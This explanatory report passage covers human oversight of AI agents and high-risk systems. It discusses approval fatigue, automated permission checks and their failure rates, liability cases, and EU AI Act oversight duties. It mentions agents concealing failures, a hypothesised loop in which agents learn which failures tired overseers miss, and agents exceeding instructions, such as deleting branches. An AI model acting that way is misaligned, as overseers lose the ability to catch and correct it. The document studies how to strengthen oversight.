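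Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing a request, so they rarely need to interrupt it. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong, perhaps after learning to recognize problems. In this report's terms, the user has moved from an advisory system to a supervised one. Salerno and colleagues found the same habit among their respondents, 69.2% of whom said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works.

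The change may also reflect who becomes an experienced user. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and run to early 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users may interrupt an agent more often without catching more dangerous actions. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified the reasons, which adds some uncertainty. The developer in the checkout example might well interrupt her agent for choosing the wrong test, yet miss it deleting the branches because she is making coffee. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than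 45 minutes in January 2026, long enough for a vigilance decrement.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems get worse with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the user has two jobs, which for the developer are getting the checkout page fixed and judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes the tests. Delegating more work also leaves her less able to step in when the agent fails, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to software agents.

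Developers often train AI systems on human approval, which could create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and hide complications, which would make users check even less. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer tends to miss.

To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy:

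| Kind of remedy | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, choose when to see it, answer questions about their assumptions, and explicitly verify consequential steps |
| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do alone, group related changes for review, automate checks that need no judgement, and design screens that direct attention to what matters |
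| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times, disagreements and requests for more information, plant known errors, and audit past decisions |
| Training | Practise the work without AI, learn how agents typically fail, and learn to notice one's own fading attention |
| Workload | Enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and share long tasks across shifts |
| Role design | Choose overseers who know the work, have no stake in approving it, and earn rewards for careful review instead of volume |

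Planted errors seem especially useful because they directly measure *c*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, which an approval rate doesn't show. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. The proposals on roles suit companies better than individuals, because a freelance developer with a deadline can't easily appoint a disinterested overseer.

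Some steps of the argument have much better evidence than others. Older research on monitoring and Anthropic's test provide good evidence that people lose attention within a session. The evidence of lasting damage to people's abilities is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. The colonoscopy studies of doctors who had got used to AI had conflicting results on whether detection skills declined. The feedback loop is a prediction, and the paper calls it "potential". Other researchers have shown that agents sometimes conceal failures, but not that agents learn to do this from tired users.

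Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The difference is real, but the rise in interruptions suggests that some users do adapt. They also argue that better explanations will not be enough, because explanations can create unwarranted trust and no screen design can cure exhaustion.

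They also reject the view that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that view relies on future advances. The objection is fair for current agents, but it does little to show how much oversight a more reliable agent would need.

### Asking less often

A more practical reply to Mitchell and colleagues is to require approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface. At that rate, the 200-step task would contain one or two irreversible actions, and the developer could review each for five minutes and still save more than 20 minutes.

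Asking for approval less often can also be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that the safest policy does not refer every action for review. The result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, but it agrees with the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

It is hard to decide which actions count as irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, while reading a private message can lead to permanent harm if the agent passes it on. In the customer-list example, making the folder private again does not recover a list that someone has already downloaded. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is also an estimate by Claude, which judged each action separately.

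Automated checks can cover many of the remaining actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used Anthropic's check by default, and in October the company announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. When the check blocks a risky action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. According to an earlier description, if it is running in a mode without a user present, it ends the process instead. For most new sessions, the default has therefore changed from an advisory system to one that acts unless software or a person stops it.

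Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, the sessions were not a random sample, and an AI model graded the harm.

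The check also makes mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

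The developer, however, knows what she meant. The best use of her attention in an approval request would therefore be to ask her whether she also wanted to delete her colleagues' branches, rather than whether to allow a line of code. Mitchell and colleagues would probably welcome this, since their remedies include automated checks and limits on autonomy. But they would restrict the checks to matters that need no judgement, whereas Anthropic's check involves judging what the user intended.

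Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents with 21 research proposals. It finds that the only alternative to constant permission requests is often an AI reviewer that users can barely control. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that US law doesn't hold an agent itself responsible, so any liability must fall on a person or company. In a small-claims case in British Columbia, Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another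 page on the site, the airline did not accept applications after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this "remarkable submission" amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

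Moffatt had no control over the chatbot, which only gave information. The case is therefore a better guide to a company's duty to its customers than to the position of someone whose own agent causes harm.

California has addressed that situation more directly with AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence about causation or whether the harm was foreseeable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no examples of defendants who had used the autonomy defence successfully. The law therefore rules out an argument that was already weak, and does not settle how to divide responsibility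 between the user and the maker.

Suppose a freelance developer in California approves "python3 setup.py", and the script deletes a client's order records. If the client sues, the developer can't use the defense that the agent acted by itself, but can argue that a careful person would not have foreseen the deletion. The agent's maker would point out that the developer approved the command, and the developer would reply that the request did not show what the command would do. The click is good evidence that the developer agreed to something, but it does little to show that they understood it. If courts give the click too much weight, approval requests will turn users into "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

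If an automated check let the same command through, the developer never saw it, so the maker has a weaker case for blaming the developer for that action. The maker could still argue that the developer chose to rely on the check and ignored advice to review high-stakes changes personally. That argument is weaker if the check was the default and stronger if the developer had switched off all the safeguards. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of liability to consumers "wide open".

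In a 2026 ruling involving Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the person who directs an agent into a password-protected website is the one responsible for the access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). The ruling favors the makers of agents, but it concerns a computer fraud statute, so it would be a stretch to conclude that users are also liable for every mistake an agent makes once it is on the site.

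The treatment of mistaken purchases, for example, remains unsettled. If a shopper asks for a $40 blender and the agent buys one for $400, the shopper authorised a purchase but not that one. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". The bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, a problem that bankers discussed in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A $50 limit enforced by the bank would have blocked the purchase and given the bank a record of how much the shopper had agreed to spend.

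## The EU AI Act's duty of effective oversight

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires *effective oversight* of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, and systems that keep certain products safe. The requirement is meant to prevent harm, whereas the Air Canada ruling and California's AB 316 deal with who pays after an AI system has caused harm.

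An AI in a benefits office might assess claims for a carer's allowance and recommend whether to pay them. The system is advisory because a caseworker makes the decision.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the *provider*, the body that develops or markets the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

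- *Understand* what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. The caseworker should know, for example, if the provider tested the AI on very few claims from self-employed people.
- *Remain aware* of automation bias.
- *Interpret* the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance that the claimant qualifies, or that the claim ranks above 80% of others.
- *Disregard, override or reverse* the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case.
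- *Stop* the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14's list covers both advisory and supervised systems. A caseworker who receives recommendations mostly needs to be able to disregard them, while a stop button matters more when the AI pays or refuses claims by itself. The article thus uses "oversight" more broadly than Baum and Laux, who reserve the word for people on the loop.

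The requirement about automation bias is the weakest, because people who know about a bias can still have it. In the trial described earlier, wrong advice misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI. A provider could arguably satisfy the wording with a warning on the screen. Hiding the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded an initial judgment would probably reduce the bias more, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require it.

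A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed to a watchlist. It limits the system to an advisory role, because the body using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

If two checkers each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and judge independently, both will confirm only 4%. But if the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the person operating the system. The rule also doesn't apply where it is disproportionate under EU or national law in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

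### What the provider and the deployer must each do

A provider can build an override button, but only the *deployer*, the body that uses the system, can authorise a caseworker to press it. Here the deployer is the benefits office. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Those logs could help a claimant who appeals, but they may record only what the AI recommended, not whether the caseworker read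 the file.

This division of duties leaves some doubt about who is responsible for the overseer's workload. A caseworker with 160 claims to decide in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, even if the provider's testers had 20 minutes. Article 26 doesn't mention time, although "necessary support" could reasonably include it. The article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A careful provider should therefore state in its instructions how long a proper check takes, which would make it harder for the deployer to claim that three minutes is enough.

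### Which advisory tools are high-risk

These duties cover only high-risk systems, and a provider usually can't avoid them by arguing that its tool is low-risk because a person makes the final decision. Recommendations count as AI output under the Act's definition, which appears in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the same non-binding guidelines, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human. The class depends on the system's intended purpose.

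Some systems with a high-risk purpose are nevertheless exempt because they don't materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can qualify if its intended use is to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
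- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exemptions apply to a system that profiles people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

Whether a tool that sorts benefit claims or one that drafts refusals is exempt depends on exactly what it does. The table applies the draft guidelines and the European Commission's examples for public benefits, assuming that the exempt tools don't profile anyone.

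| What the tool does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends each claim to the office responsible for it | Not high-risk | It doesn't assess eligibility |
| Files claims by type and returns incomplete forms | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Ranks eligible claimants by priority | High-risk | It affects who gets help and when |
| Flags claims for possible fraud | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a payment |
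| Reads the file and drafts a refusal | High-risk | It recommends a specific outcome |
| Improves the wording of a refusal that a caseworker has written | Exempt | The human work is already complete |

The tool that flags possible fraud is high-risk even though a caseworker investigates every flag. A drafted refusal also has no effect until the caseworker sends it, but it is a specific recommendation, and the Commission considers such recommendations too influential to count as preparatory.

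It seems best to treat a tool as high-risk if it writes the reasons after a caseworker has clicked "refuse", though the Act doesn't clearly settle the question. The exemption is for improving finished work, and the tool's provider could argue that the human decision was already complete. But in one of the Commission's examples, managers write promotion reports, including their justifications, before an AI improves the language without adding new content. The refusal tool adds content, and the claimant will rely on it when deciding whether to appeal. Having to write the reasons might also have made the caseworker realise that they were weak.

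The exemption for summaries is more worrying. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker if the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A summary that omits a diagnosis could lead to a wrongful refusal. The human review is supposed to prevent this, but once the tool is exempt, Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to make that review effective. People often use summaries to avoid reading the original, so the caseworker may well skip the reports.

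Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. If sorting, summarising and drafting tools work together and jointly influence individual decisions, the Commission treats them as one system.

Classifying systems by their purpose also avoids a difficulty with the SCHUFA ruling. Under the Act, a credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even if another company decides on the loan, so the agency doesn't need to know how heavily each lender relies on the score.

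### The new deadlines

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

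The delay gives authorities time to put the necessary standards and support in place, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This is reasonable, since providers would otherwise have had to design for "effective" oversight with little guidance on what that means. But people whose claims an AI assesses in the meantime won't have these protections.

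If a system intended for public authorities is already in use before the new deadline, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 doesn't have to comply with the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes the model's design. This gives companies a reason to introduce systems early and leave them unchanged, though a credit model that nobody updates will probably become less accurate.

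The regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 and the exemptions in Article 6(3) unchanged. Providers that use an exemption must still document and register it, but with less information. The regulation also weakened a more general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations must now support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need competent, trained overseers under Article 26.

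The changes go further for products, where the Commission can limit Article 14 and some other requirements if product law provides at least equivalent protection. Machinery has moved to its own legislation, which must include comparable requirements for high-risk AI by August 2028.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight policies

Extra time will help only if people can do what the law asks of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they ask for something people generally can't deliver. His argument has five steps:

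1. Oversight policies rely on people to notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations don't solve the problem.
3. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
4. They still make flawed or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human check.
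5. When an algorithm causes harm, they shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake and away from the agency and the developer.

Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

A lot of evidence supports the second step, including Anthropic's test of approval requests and the bail study in which most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a few of those judges did better than the algorithm, and Lu's loan evaluators improved on theirs. The evidence therefore shows that oversight often fails, especially when errors are rare or time is short, but not that it must fail.

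The fourth step is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether a government would have rejected an algorithm if it could not have promised a human check. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest something similar in the private sector, where a manager's click let employers regard their tools as decision support. The fifth step describes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and the Tempe case is a partial example.

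The AI Act is less exposed to Green's objection than a policy that relies on oversight alone, because it also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and risk management. Article 14 particularly addresses risks that remain after providers have met these requirements, so a provider can't excuse a poor model on the grounds that a caseworker oversees it. However, most providers of stand-alone systems outside biometrics will assess their own compliance. These providers won't need to persuade the public, or usually even an outside assessor, that the oversight works before they sell the system.

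### What overseers need to succeed

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out four conditions that an overseer must meet:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can change what the system does or what results from it.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the system and the situation.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can direct their own actions, which fatigue or distraction can prevent.
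- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to achieve what the oversight is for.

These conditions help explain why oversight fails in different ways. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to hold fire but knew little beyond what the software showed them. A caseworker might have the power and information to correct a wrong refusal but be too tired by the end of the day to notice the mistake.

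Article 14 covers the first two conditions fairly well, because it requires that overseers be able to understand, override and stop the system. It does less about self-control, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires fitting intentions. If the benefits office rewards caseworkers for the number of claims they close, a competent and well-trained caseworker still has a reason to accept whatever the AI recommends.

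### An experiment with biased recommendations

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or an AI programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with experts on fair AI, policymakers and some of the participants.

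Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less gender-biased when they used the fair AI, though their own biases still had an effect. Improving the AI therefore helped more than having a professional check its recommendations.

In the interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, they may have lacked fitting intentions, at least if the purpose of the oversight was to prevent discrimination. The interviews also showed that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. People might behave differently with real applicants than in an experiment, but the result is hard to dismiss because the participants worked in the relevant professions.

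Even a well-meaning overseer would struggle to see this kind of bias in individual cases. Suppose an AI recommends 50% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified female applicants. If a recruiter reviews 20 men and 20 women, the AI will on average recommend ten men and eight women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the figures would be about 500 and 400, which is much stronger evidence of bias. Someone therefore has to look at the results as a whole.

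### Oversight in several layers

Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that institutions should plan for overseers' mistakes, as democracies do for those of officials. Laux's principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their time in the role, having several people decide together and holding overseers accountable. In the benefits office, a second team could regularly review the caseworkers' decisions, and the office could rotate caseworkers so that nobody spends years approving the same AI's recommendations.

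Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into layers with different tasks. In the *real-time* layer, a caseworker corrects individual recommendations before they do harm. In the *systemic* layer, analysts study many decisions and change the AI or the way people use it. In the *compliance* layer, officials enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, if an update makes the AI misread the income of people who care for two relatives, each caseworker may see only one or two odd refusals. An analyst could notice that refusals of these claims have doubled, and a compliance officer could then require the office to have the AI corrected.

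They also describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In *handover*, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person must recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In *synergy*, the human and the AI together do better than either alone. The Act does not specify which of these "effective" oversight requires. Requiring synergy would probably disqualify many current arrangements, since Vaccaro and colleagues did not find synergy on average.

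Layered oversight is a good answer to part of Green's argument because it doesn't depend on one tired person noticing everything, and it gives managers and analysts some of the responsibility that might otherwise fall on the caseworker. But it doesn't guarantee that any layer will work. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, and that it may not be humanly possible in some situations. In those situations, Green is right that a government shouldn't use the promise of human oversight to justify the system.

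### How to test whether oversight works

An inspector can easily check whether a system has a stop button and whether caseworkers have attended a course, but it is much harder to check whether those caseworkers would notice a wrong refusal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting.

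Suppose the benefits office adds 20 deliberately wrong recommendations to the caseworkers' normal work, making sure that none can affect a real claimant, and the caseworkers correct 12. That is 60% of the errors, but with such a small test the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they correct 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. But adding that many errors takes more work, and it may make the caseworkers more alert than usual, in which case the test would overestimate how well they normally do.

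The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. Whether catching 60% is enough depends partly on how many correct recommendations the caseworkers wrongly overturn. In the error model, if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, caseworkers who catch 60% of its errors reduce the total number of errors only if they overturn less than about 3.2% of its correct recommendations. A regulator might also reasonably give more weight to wrongful refusals than to wrongful payments, since a refusal can leave someone without money for food.

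A good test result may not last or apply elsewhere. The provider might test the system with experienced caseworkers, while the deployer gives the job to new staff who have three minutes per claim. An update could remove the errors caseworkers had learned to spot and introduce others. If oversight then fails, the provider can blame the workload and the deployer can blame the design. Testing in each office, and again after major updates, would make it easier to tell who is right, but small offices may struggle to afford it.

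The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, offers practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its most important recommendation is a "presumption of automation by default". If people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself and arrange effective oversight. This would stop the benefits office from assuming that a caseworker's signature makes the process safe, although it is not a legal interpretation.

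The EDPS also warns against assuming that an AI system will detect situations it can't handle. It recommends building in limits that stop the system or change its behaviour in those situations. For example, a benefits system should alert a caseworker, and hand over the case if necessary, when official income records contradict what the claimant declared. This is more useful than asking the caseworker to watch every claim equally closely, but it won't catch errors in claims where the system detects nothing unusual.

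Overseers also need real authority. The EDPS cites a case where they lacked it. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, set grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but however expert its members were, they had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The EDPS recommends that the overseer's screen show how confident the system is and why it reached its result, in a design that encourages critical thinking. These features are sensible, but they had mixed results in the studies described earlier. The benefits office should therefore test such a screen on its own caseworkers, with some wrong recommendations included, before relying on it to protect claimants.
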